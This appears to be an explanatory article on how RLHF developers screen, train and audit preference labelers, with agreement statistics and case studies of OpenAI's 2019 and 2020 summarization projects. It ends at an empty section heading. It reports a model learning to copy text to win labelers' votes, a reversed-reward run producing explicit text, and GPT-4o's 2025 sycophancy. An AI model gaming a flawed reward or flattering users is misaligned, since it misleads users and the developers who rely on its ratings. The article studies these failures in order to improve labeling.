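# Screening, training and checking preference annotators against researchers' judgments

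## Preference labels, researcher labels and how agreement is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. These judgments are usually preference comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two or more responses, then marks the better one. Developers pay labelers (also called annotators, raters or crowdworkers) to make thousands of these comparisons.

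A model trained this way picks up whatever its labelers reward, so developers choose labelers carefully and check their judgments. One common check uses researcher labels, which are comparisons that members of the research team made themselves. The developers count how often a labeler and a researcher choose the same response, and use this agreement rate to help decide which labelers to hire, correct or let go. The aim is calibration, which means bringing labelers' judgments into line with a reference standard, in this case the opinions of a few researchers. A rising agreement rate may mean that the labels have improved or only that the labelers have learned the researchers' taste, and developers can't tell which from the rate alone.

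### From comparisons to a reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies what earns a reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this often goes badly because success is hard to define, and a system that maximizes a flawed definition tends to exploit its loopholes. Most people can choose between two summaries, though few could write a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this gap between judging and producing as a core reason preference data works so well.

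Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the mechanics for a model that summarizes posts from the forum site Reddit. Labelers compared pairs of summaries. A second model, the reward model, then learned to predict their choices. It takes a post x and a summary y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each comparison, training pushes down the quantity

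−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first summary. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the chosen summary scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the penalty falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the penalty is 1.31, and training shifts the scores the other way.

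Only the gap between scores matters, so a score has no meaning on its own. The formula doesn't account for whether the labeler was right, so a careless or mistaken label affects the reward model as much as a careful one. In the last stage, the language model trains against the reward model, producing responses and adjusting toward those with higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. A habit that labelers share can therefore pass into the reward model and then into the finished language model.

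By 2026, human comparisons were one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses RLHF alongside verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or a piece of code, and rubric rewards, where a language model scores a response against written criteria. A model can also compare responses in place of a human labeler. For some tasks, developers need no judge because they can automatically pair a correct solution with an incorrect one.

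Human labelers are still part of the process. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a 2025 model family, which lists labeling services and paid contractors among its data sources. ConductAtlas reproduces an extract from the company's card for Claude Opus 4.8 that names "preference selection" as one of the jobs platform workers do. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mentions data from "human trainers and researchers" without giving amounts. According to Lambert, the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown as of 2026.

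### Why there is no answer sheet

Most preference comparisons have no answer key. Lambert points out that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be right or all of them wrong. One summary of a post may be shorter and another more complete, and someone has to decide how much completeness is worth.

Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and explained that they hired labelers because they had too little time to do all the comparisons themselves. Under that definition, a researcher's label is correct more or less because a researcher gave it. Any label that counts as correct when someone scores a labeler is called a gold label, whoever made it and whether or not it is right.

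The word "gold" comes from simpler annotation work. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide from Bloomberg, mentions gold tasks as one way to check crowdworkers, whom it recommends for simple projects that need little skill or training. Gold labels can be wrong even in such work. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) collects estimates of wrong labels in well-known datasets, including about 6% in the test portion of a standard collection for finding names in text and nearly 24% in one for extracting relations between them. A second look can usually establish that a label in those tasks is wrong, but it is much less clear what would show that a gold label preferring one piece of dating advice to another is wrong.

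Annotators may not have a preference to record. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people with no opinion on a question answered it anyway, and answered differently when asked again months later. They accept that many comparisons, especially between a clearly good and a clearly bad response, rest on stable preferences, but they worry about value-laden ones. When they removed the least consistent annotators from two datasets of human ratings, the majority verdict on whether the content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The choice of whose labels to keep therefore had a large effect, though this does not establish that the new verdicts were closer to the truth.

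### Screening, onboarding and auditing

Developers have three quite different ways of acting on labelers, and a phrase like "quality control" can cover all of them.

In screening, applicants take a test before they produce any data, and the developer keeps those who do well. This can raise the agreement rate without changing anyone's judgment, because it removes people who often disagree with the researchers. However, scores on short tests are noisy. A labeler who would match the researchers on 70% of comparisons in the long run can easily score 60% or 80% on a test of twenty. Some of those who pass will therefore have been lucky, and their agreement will tend to drop on later work.

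Onboarding, the instructions, practice and feedback that labelers receive before regular work begins, changes how they judge. Klie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which more intensive training was associated with higher agreement, even for experts, who may know a field without knowing what a particular project requires. The worry about taste is also greatest during onboarding, because feedback would raise agreement with a researcher whether it explained a factual error or conveyed the researcher's fondness for short sentences.

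Auditing detects bad or changed work after labeling has started. The developer may mix hidden test items, which are unmarked comparisons with a known gold label, in with the ordinary ones, or may compare each labeler with the majority of the others. An audit can catch problems such as drift, a gradual change in the standard a labeler applies, which can result from fatigue or practice. Audits improve the labels only if the developer acts on the results. Klie and colleagues list three options, which are retraining the labeler (a repeat of onboarding), sending the batch back, and removing the labeler from the workforce (a late form of screening).

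Real projects mix screening and training. Stiennon and colleagues gave new labelers feedback during a paid training period, then kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 account of OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a screening test and an onboarding process as separate steps. Either arrangement can be sensible, but if a project both screens and trains labelers and reports only the final agreement rate, a reader cannot tell whether the labelers learned anything. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people before and after training, on comparisons they had not yet seen.

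There is less evidence that these methods improve labels than their popularity suggests. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets. They call the methods good practice because respected textbooks recommend them and many projects use them, but they add that few studies have measured their effect on quality.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is how consistently a judgment repeats, either when the same person makes it twice or when different people each make it once. Validity is how well a label measures what it is meant to measure. The agreement rate between labelers is direct evidence of reliability, but validity cannot be measured directly, at least for something as hard to define as the quality of a response.

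Unreliable labels cannot be very valid, because when two people contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong or the question is badly put. But reliable labels can still be invalid. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a survey of agreement measures, Artstein and Poesio use the example of two witnesses who give the same mistaken account because they share a prejudice.

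*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports an experiment in which instructions to language models made some responses more assertive and others less so. Crowdworkers and experts then checked the responses for factual errors. Crowdworkers reported more errors in the less assertive responses than in ordinary ones, while experts found fewer. The crowdworkers were partly judging tone when they had been asked about facts.

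If a whole pool of labelers shares this preference for confident responses, they will agree with one another, and each will probably give the same answer again next month. The reward model will learn to score confident responses higher. Comparing the labelers with researchers will expose the problem only if the researchers checked the facts. If the researchers skimmed the responses and also preferred the confident one, the agreement rate will be high.

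A retest would not catch a consistent misreading either. Ghafouri and colleagues make this point about an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the developer meant something wider. The annotator's answers are stable and sincere, but they measure the wrong thing. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. Tight deadlines can do the same if annotators under pressure all fall back on the same shortcut.

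Surface features seem to sway people more in some settings than in others. *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, cites a study of another platform, Search Arena, where users favored responses with more citations even when the citations did not support the claims. SciArena's own users preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people preferred fewer citations in total and penalized responses whose citations did not match the reference list, although response length still had a marked effect on their votes. A developer therefore cannot assume that a bias found in one pool of labelers is either present or absent in another.

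### Agreement beyond chance

Before anyone can argue about what agreement means, the number itself needs some repair. Two people who never read the responses will still agree some of the time. On a choice between two responses, pure guessing produces agreement on half of the comparisons. On a choice among four it produces a quarter. The standard correction is

chance-corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

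The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as chance. The simplest assumption is that guessers pick every option equally often, so chance agreement is one divided by the number of options. Cohen's kappa, the best-known coefficient, instead estimates chance agreement from how often each rater used each answer. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information, and agree on 70. If guesses are uniform, chance agreement is 0.5 and the corrected figure is 0.4. But one person labelled 30 of the utterances as statements and the other labelled 40. Multiplying the two people's frequencies for each answer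 and adding the results gives a chance agreement of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

The gap is much wider when most answers fall in one category. If both people call 95% of utterances statements, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so an observed rate of 90% is slightly below chance. James describes the resulting problem, sometimes called the kappa paradox, that kappa can be low when nearly all answers are the same, even though the raters hardly ever disagree. The problem is usually mild for preference comparisons. If the developer shuffles which response appears first, "first" and "second" should each be right about half the time, and kappa will be close to the uniform figure.

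Three early projects at OpenAI and Anthropic reported how often their labelers agreed with researchers. With uniform guessing, the correction changes their order:

| Options per comparison | Observed agreement | Chance | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |

After correction for guessing, the 46% four-way rate is almost level with the 63% rate, and slightly ahead, although it looks far worse before correction. The 77% rate is 14 points higher than the 63% rate before correction and about twice as high after it. A labeler would have a corrected value of 0.54 if they shared the researcher's view on 54% of comparisons and guessed at random on the other 46%. Half of those guesses would match the researcher's choice, adding 23 points and bringing the raw rate to 77%. Real labelers do not work like that, but the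 example shows how much guessing could contribute to a rate that looks respectable.

Agreement figures also depend on how ties are counted. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had pairs of graduate students compare responses to 720 prompts, with "no preference" as a third option. The students gave identical answers 59% of the time. Counting "no preference" as compatible with either response raised the figure to 81%. A weighted kappa, which treats opposite choices as a worse disagreement than a choice against a tie, was 0.40. Readers therefore need to know how a project counted ties to interpret a figure such as "81% agreement".

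Chance correction removes only the effect of guessing. If half the pairs in a set of two-way comparisons are so lopsided that everyone agrees, and the other half are so close that everyone chooses at random, observed agreement will be 75% and corrected agreement 0.5, however skilled the labelers are. Replacing some of the close pairs with obvious ones would raise both figures without changing anyone's judgment. The three projects in the table used different kinds of text and different mixtures of easy and hard pairs, and choosing the best of four responses is a different task from choosing the better of two. The corrected values are fairer to compare than the raw ones, but they can't be used to rank the three groups of labelers by skill.

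## OpenAI's 2019 experiments: labelers who rewarded copying

In September 2019, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early attempt to train a language model on people's comparisons of its writing. They trained versions of GPT-2, a model with 774 million parameters, for four tasks. Two style tasks were to continue a passage from a book so that it became happier or more vividly descriptive. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The style tasks needed 5,000 comparisons each. The main summarizers needed 60,000, and they won nearly every contest that the labelers judged, mostly by copying sentences from the source text.

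The labelers worked through Scale AI, a data-labeling company. They picked the best of four texts for each prompt, so they could compare several options after reading the prompt once. The reward model used a four-way version of the pairwise formula. The predicted probability of a choice was e^r for the chosen text, where r is the text's score, divided by the sum of e^r over all four texts. The penalty was the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If all four scores are equal, the probability is 0.25 and the penalty is 1.39.

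An earlier version used ratings from 1 to 10. The team found it hard to judge labelers by these ratings, because two good labelers could use the scale differently, and because a lazy labeler could pass the filter if most scores were 7 or 8.

### Calibration at one remove

The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had labeled themselves. For TL;DR posts, they wrote a few lines explaining that a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the text. For news articles, they added that quotations had to appear verbatim in the original. Neither set of instructions mentioned copying, and a sentence copied from a post could hardly add information that was not in it.

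Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted labelers and collected comparisons on which several of them agreed. It mixed these comparisons into the work of a larger group of freelancers as hidden test items, used the answers to estimate each freelancer's reliability, and removed those who did badly. It only sometimes checked labels against a small number of gold labels from the authors as well.

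Most of the time, then, a freelancer had to match Scale's trusted labelers, not the researchers. If the trusted labelers had misread the task, freelancers who misread it the same way would have scored better on the test. Choosing items on which several people agreed probably also favored easy items, which are a poor test of how a labeler handles close calls.

The test items also became recognizable over time. They came from the original GPT-2, so they looked like everything else in the queue at first, but they stood out as training changed the model's output. A labeler could in principle have judged them carefully and rushed the rest, though the researchers don't report that anyone did. More importantly, these items could not test how labelers responded to behaviors the model learned during training.

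### Two versions of the agreement rate

After collecting the data, the authors sampled 100 comparisons that five labelers had each answered, and two authors labeled every one. The authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. In the main text they put their agreement with the labelers at 38% on sentiment (the "happier" task) and 46% on TL;DR. In the appendix, however, they give those two figures for agreement between labelers:

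| Who is compared | Sentiment | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |

The appendix is more detailed, so the main text may have taken its numbers from the wrong row. If it did, the rate for TL;DR is 38% (about 0.17 after correction for guessing) rather than 46% (0.28). The higher figure makes this project look about equal to a later one.

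In both versions, the labelers fell well short of the authors' agreement with each other, but the versions point to different kinds of labeler error. If labelers shared the authors' standard but made random mistakes, an author and a labeler should agree more often than two labelers do, because only one of the pair is careless. The appendix's sentiment figures fit this pattern. In its TL;DR figures, two labelers agreed more often than an author and a labeler did, as would happen if the labelers shared a standard that the authors did not hold. The gap is only eight points, with a margin of error of five on the author–labeler figure, so this is only weak evidence.

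All of these comparisons also used text from the original GPT-2, which rarely copied. Most of the TL;DR comparisons in the sample probably contained no copied sentence, so a labeler who always chose copies could have passed this check.

### A summarizer that copied

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post announcing the work, gives the share of sentences in each model's summaries that did not appear in the source. The table subtracts those figures from 100% to show the share that was copied. It also shows the results of the authors' own accuracy check, in which they read 30 summaries per dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported.

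| Model | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, news | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries, then on comparisons | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on comparisons only | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Training on comparisons turned copying from something the model did occasionally into its main method. Later researchers have seen similar growth in other surface features. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which a slight bias toward longer responses in the preference data became dramatic after training.

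Three labelers judged summaries of 1,024 texts from each dataset. By majority vote, the model trained only on comparisons beat the human reference summary 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news. It also beat the version that had first trained on human-written summaries, by 80% to 20% on TL;DR and 74% to 26% on news. But a baseline that copied even more crudely, by reproducing the first three sentences of the text, beat it 55% of the time on TL;DR and 60% on news.

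The model varied what it copied. Its summaries began with the first three words of the source for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of posts that opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hello" or "okay". The researchers were reluctant to attribute this to the reward model, since the original GPT-2 skipped such openings too.

### Why labelers chose the copies

OpenAI's first explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. GPT-2 and the models trained on human-written summaries often paraphrased badly, swapping names or joining sentences in ways that made them false. When the original model copied, the summary was usually true. Labelers who penalized inaccuracy, as their instructions required, would therefore have rewarded copying even if they didn't prefer it for its own sake.

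This explains why the copier beat other models, but not why labelers also preferred it to summaries written by people, which OpenAI found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. A second explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly, and checking whether a summary's words appear in the source takes much less time than deciding whether it represents the source fairly. OpenAI suspected that labelers followed the rule "if the summary copies, then select it." It inferred this from which summaries won, and reports no timings or explanations from the labelers.

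Some of those human summaries were also poor. One Reddit user wrote a long post about loving a musician's songs and summarized it as "Emma music gud yes very love magic". The trained model skipped the post's opening line and copied the next four sentences almost word for word. This was also a weak summary, but a conscientious reader could easily prefer it to the user's.

Evidence from the following year suggests that the labelers judged news summaries better than it had seemed, and perhaps Reddit summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers much more closely, and these labelers still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. In 20 of the 143 judgments the researchers examined, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher on a seven-point scale. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point of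 the article, and ten contained information that was not in it. This was probably because the reference summaries were highlights from the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

So some of the 84% preference on news probably came from bad reference summaries. On Reddit posts, simple copying did poorly with the 2020 labelers, which is consistent with the 2019 labelers having taken a shortcut. But the 2020 team also kept only posts whose human summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). That filter would have excluded the seven-word tribute to Emma, and it made the human summaries harder to beat than in 2019.

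### Labels that arrived during training

For its main summarizers, OpenAI collected labels during training. The language model wrote new summaries, labelers compared them, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. The team did this because a reward model trained only on the original GPT-2's writing may score summaries inaccurately once the language model has changed. The approach seemed to help, since labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a model trained on 60,000 labels of the original output by about 65% to 35%.

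Live collection left little time to check labels. Scale typically had about 30 minutes to return each one. If one comparison in ten were a hidden test item and judging a labeler took ten test items, the labeler would have produced 90 ordinary labels before anyone acted. Some of these could already have been used to train the reward model, as OpenAI's researchers found with their own poor labelers. They often noticed that label quality had fallen only after a training run had finished, and they blamed live collection for their failure to detect and penalize the copying shortcut.

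The harm from detecting labeling mistakes late depends on the kind of mistake. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that reversed randomly chosen labels in a public preference dataset. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for a smaller reward model, and 33% for a larger one. Random errors partly cancel out. Even so, noisier labels made the scores follow response length more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.16 on clean labels to 0.39 when half were reversed. A shortcut that many labelers share is worse than random error in one respect, because its mistakes all point the same way and collecting more labels does not average them out.

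Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches instead, leaving time to check each batch before training on it. Their experiments could not cleanly test whether this would help. They had expected live collection to be crucial and had built the whole process around it, so they collected even the labels for their experiments on the original model's output under the same deadline.

Live training could also go wrong when labelers followed their instructions. In one run, a programming error reversed the reward. Labelers were giving very low ratings to sexually explicit text, as instructed, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had ended. They suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

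### Evaluation by the same pool

The 96% and 84% figures came from Scale's labelers, working under the same instructions they had used to produce the training data. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high win rate shows that the reward model predicted the labelers' choices and that the language model learned to satisfy it. The rate would be just as high if the labelers' standard were bad. Labelers who choose copies during training will choose them again in the final test, so a model that wrongly learned to copy will score well.

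The researchers printed samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They also labeled results on their own throughout the project, but felt "epistemically uneasy" about publishing the numbers and did so only for the accuracy check. Thirty summaries per dataset is a small sample, but the gap between 26 and 11 accurate summaries on TL;DR is too large to attribute to chance. The check supports the first explanation for copying, though it measured only whether summaries were accurate, not whether they were good.

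Bansal and Maini (2025) tried to measure how much a shared pool of annotators can bias an evaluation in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*. They used two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to stand in for the annotators at two companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same smaller model on each set. Both then judged the two trained models. Claude preferred the one trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o split almost evenly, so the ranking depended on the judge. Language models may favor their own style more or less than people do, though, so the size of the effect among human labelers is still unknown.

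A similar problem reached the public in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and validating their doubts and anger. The ratings came from users rather than paid labelers, and OpenAI thought several changes together caused the problem, but the users who tested the model were again the kind of people whose approval had helped train it.

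### Would closer calibration have prevented the copying?

OpenAI's researchers believed that data quality was the main limit on their results. That is plausible, and the TL;DR labelers' 96% verdict plainly did not match the researchers' own opinion of the summaries. But the experiment can't show how much of the copying was due to weak calibration, because no group that agreed more closely with the researchers labeled the same texts.

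Labelers who agreed more closely with the researchers might well have trained the model to copy too. In training, labelers chose among summaries the model had written, and the human reference summaries were not among the options. Early on, only about one in five of the model's summaries was accurate, so a careful labeler would often have had to choose between a copied sentence and a false paraphrase. The researchers would presumably have picked the copied sentence as well. Calibration could have changed the outcome only when labelers passed over an accurate summary in the model's own words for a copied one, and nobody counted how often that happened.

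Low agreement did not always lead to an obvious failure. On sentiment, the labelers disagreed with the researchers about as much as they did on TL;DR, yet they preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time, and the researchers considered the results good. The 88% figure comes from the same pool of labelers, so it should be treated with the same caution. Sentiment may have gone better because choosing the happiest continuation offers fewer shortcuts than choosing the best summary.

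Much the same team returned to summarization a year later. It stopped collecting labels live and worked far more closely with its labelers, but it also used larger models and cleaner data. Comparing the two projects therefore cannot isolate the effect of calibration either.

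## OpenAI's 2020 summarization project: training labelers with researcher feedback

Stiennon and colleagues tried to bring their labelers' idea of a good summary closer to their own. They recruited labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and dealt with them directly instead of leaving most of the teaching to Scale. They collected comparisons in batches, as the 2019 team had planned to do. The training set took thousands of labeler hours and a good deal of the researchers' time. The procedure grew stricter as the project went on, so the earliest labels had the least checking.

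### Teaching the task

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to do the same, discussed disagreements with them, and then wrote instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the post's purpose, brevity and matching its style. The instructions gave no firm rules for trading one quality against another. The researchers wrote that labelers would learn this "through practice and feedback on our website".

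New labelers were then paid to work through a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, the website immediately showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept people who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with them. The researchers don't report either minimum or how many people failed.

Labelers must have learned different things from this feedback depending on how it was explained. One of the project's published examples is a post by a woman anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, because her own mother had left when she was 14. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and giving offense. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second. Pointing out the inaccuracy to a labeler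 who had missed it would improve the label by almost anyone's standard. Telling a labeler who had seen and minded it that essence matters more than accuracy would teach them the researchers' priorities, but both kinds of feedback would raise agreement with the researchers.

### Checking the work

Before each comparison, labelers read the summaries without the post and wrote down what they took them to mean. The researchers found that this exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss. This step is one of the few in the procedure that could improve labels without biasing them toward anyone's taste. Labelers then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

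Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool that others also answered. The researchers used the overlap as a crude measure of quality and could show labelers the cases where they disagreed with others. The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons themselves to see how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask questions and argue over difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers held office hours and sometimes settled disagreements in one-to-one video calls. They kept good labelers for the whole project and fired the lowest performers.

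Stiennon and colleagues don't report agreement rates from before training, so readers can't tell how much of the final agreement came from teaching labelers and how much from dismissing some of them. The chat room could also have raised agreement by spreading conventions among the labelers, whether or not those conventions were good.

### How closely labelers matched the researchers

In the best-known result, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, with a standard error of two points. This figure covers only comparisons between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, the kind of comparison the researchers had labeled most. Weighting each labeler by the amount of work they did gave an estimate of 73% for the whole training set, with a standard error of three points. After correction for guessing, 77% becomes 0.54 and 73% becomes 0.46. Even the lower estimate is well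 above either version of the 2019 figure for Reddit posts, although the tasks differed.

These rates leave out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably removed many of the closest calls.

Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient labelers on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, which had already been trained against a reward model. The easiest were between a human-written summary and one from a weaker model. Because both the labelers and the comparisons differed, the range doesn't show how much labelers varied in skill.

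| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% | 69% |
| Training set | 73% | 72% |
| Final evaluation against human summaries | 73% | 73% |

In the 2019 appendix figures for Reddit posts, two labelers agreed with each other more often than with an author, which suggests that the labelers shared a standard the authors did not hold. The 2020 figures don't show this pattern. They look more like the result of labelers and researchers sharing a standard and both making random mistakes. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of the comparisons between the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries.

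Pooling labels gives some support to this reading. Where at least three labelers had answered the same comparison, taking the most common answer raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If everyone, researchers included, applied the same standard and got it right 83% of the time, with independent mistakes, two people would agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of comparisons. A majority of three labelers would be right 92% of the time and would match a researcher on about 78% of comparisons, close to the observed 77%. Random error could therefore account for most of the disagreement, though the calculation can't show whether the shared standard is a good one.

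Despite this gain, the team usually collected only one label per comparison, to cover more comparisons. It found that doubling the training data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%. At that rate, using the same number of labels to label a third as many comparisons three times each would have lowered accuracy by about 1.7%, before counting any benefit from cleaner labels. The team did not report testing this tradeoff directly.

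Close agreement between labelers and researchers also did not guarantee that the reward model would match the labelers' judgment. The researchers had people edit summaries to improve them, then compared how often other people and the reward model chose the improved version. When that version was shorter, people chose it 76% of the time and the larger reward model only 63%, so the model favored longer summaries more than the labelers did. The copying seen in 2019 did not recur, but the team was now starting from models trained on human-written summaries, and models trained that way had copied little in 2019 too.

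### When stricter filtering did not help

The researchers also used their own labels to work out how far to trust each labeler's confidence. For each labeler, they looked for a confidence level above which they expected the labeler to agree with them 80% of the time on average.

Suppose a labeler agrees with the researchers on 60% of the comparisons marked one step from the middle of the scale, 72% at two steps, 85% at three and 92% at four, with equal numbers of each. The average across all the labels is 77%, below the 80% target. Without the one-step labels it is 83%, so this labeler's threshold is two steps. Someone who often gives extreme ratings might reach 80% only at four steps. Separate thresholds for each labeler therefore allow for differences in how people use the scale.

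The team also used these thresholds to choose between reward models. It trained several versions from different random starting points and kept the one that best predicted the validation labels above the thresholds. The researchers' judgments therefore influenced the finished system in a second way, because the team selected the model for its accuracy on the comparisons where labelers were most likely to agree with researchers.

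Applying the same thresholds to the training data did not improve the reward model. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones, but the model was more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out labelers who agreed less with the researchers did not help either. Stiennon and colleagues give no figures for these tests, so the effects may have been small. The result is still some evidence against using agreement with researchers to measure how useful a labeler's data is, since removing the labelers who agreed least should then have helped at least a little.

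There are several possible explanations, none of which the team tested.

Weak labels still carry information. A label that is right 80% of the time carries about 0.28 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03, so ten doubtful labels carry roughly as much information as one confident label. That is not much, but throwing them away gains nothing. Doubtful labels also tend to fall on close pairs, and a reward model that has never trained on close pairs may be worse at judging them.

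Random mistakes may also largely cancel out. If a fraction e of labels is reversed at random, a summary that labelers would have preferred with probability p is marked as preferred with probability (1 − e)p + e(1 − p). With p at 0.8 and e at 0.3, the result is 0.62. The preference is weaker, but it still favors the same summary as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) saw this effect in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* when they reversed labels in four public datasets. The reward models' predictions moved toward 0.5 without crossing it. With 30% of labels reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

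At the lower end of that range, a model with a best accuracy of 70% would fall to 55%, close to the 50% it would get by guessing. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder loss on the benchmark RewardBench, from 0.843 to 0.757, when half the training labels were arbitrary. But about half of those labels would have been right by luck, so only about a quarter of all labels were wrong. Real mistakes are also less random than the ones in these experiments. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) says that disagreement clusters on complex or ambiguous prompts, and warns that reward models can memorize the errors there.

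A third possibility is that further filtering had fewer bad labels to remove, because the team had already tested and trained its labelers and fired the lowest performers. *WorldPM* (2025) similarly reports that removing preferences that contradicted an existing reward model's scores clearly helped on data from Quora, but helped much less on data from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site with stricter quality control. If this explanation is right, the 2020 result shows only that filtering adds little after careful screening.

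The measurements may be at fault. The researchers labeled comparisons only occasionally, so some labelers may have had "poor" agreement by chance. Stiennon and colleagues also don't say whose labels they used to score the filtered reward models. If they used labels from the excluded labelers, a filtered model could have moved closer to the researchers' judgment and still scored worse.

Later studies of filtering had mixed results. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that training on the fifth of the data with the weakest preferences, as scored by reward models, made a new reward model worse. Reversing labels identified as incorrect improved it. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets, using another reward model to score the language models trained on the cleaned data. Only one method raised the average score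 on all four datasets. It removed a comparison when more than half of six public reward models disagreed with the label. On one dataset, HelpSteer2, eight methods lowered the score. The successful method may have had an advantage, since reward models were used both to select its data and to score the results.

These methods remove individual labels that a model flags as wrong, whereas the 2020 team removed labels based on confidence and on who gave them, so the results don't directly conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, recommend excluding every annotation from anyone whose consistency falls below a threshold. The 2020 result suggests that developers should test this rule before adopting it.

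Another option is to keep every labeler and estimate how much each one's choices depend on quality. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) does this in a reanalysis of the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released. Its model multiplies the quality gap between two summaries by a number specific to the labeler, then converts the result into the probability that the labeler prefers one summary to the other. A high number means that the labeler nearly always picks the summary with the higher estimated quality, and a number near zero means that their choices depend little on estimated quality. This avoids having to either keep or drop each labeler entirely, but it gives more weight to consistent labelers whether or not the labelers' common standard is a good one.

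### A check for drift

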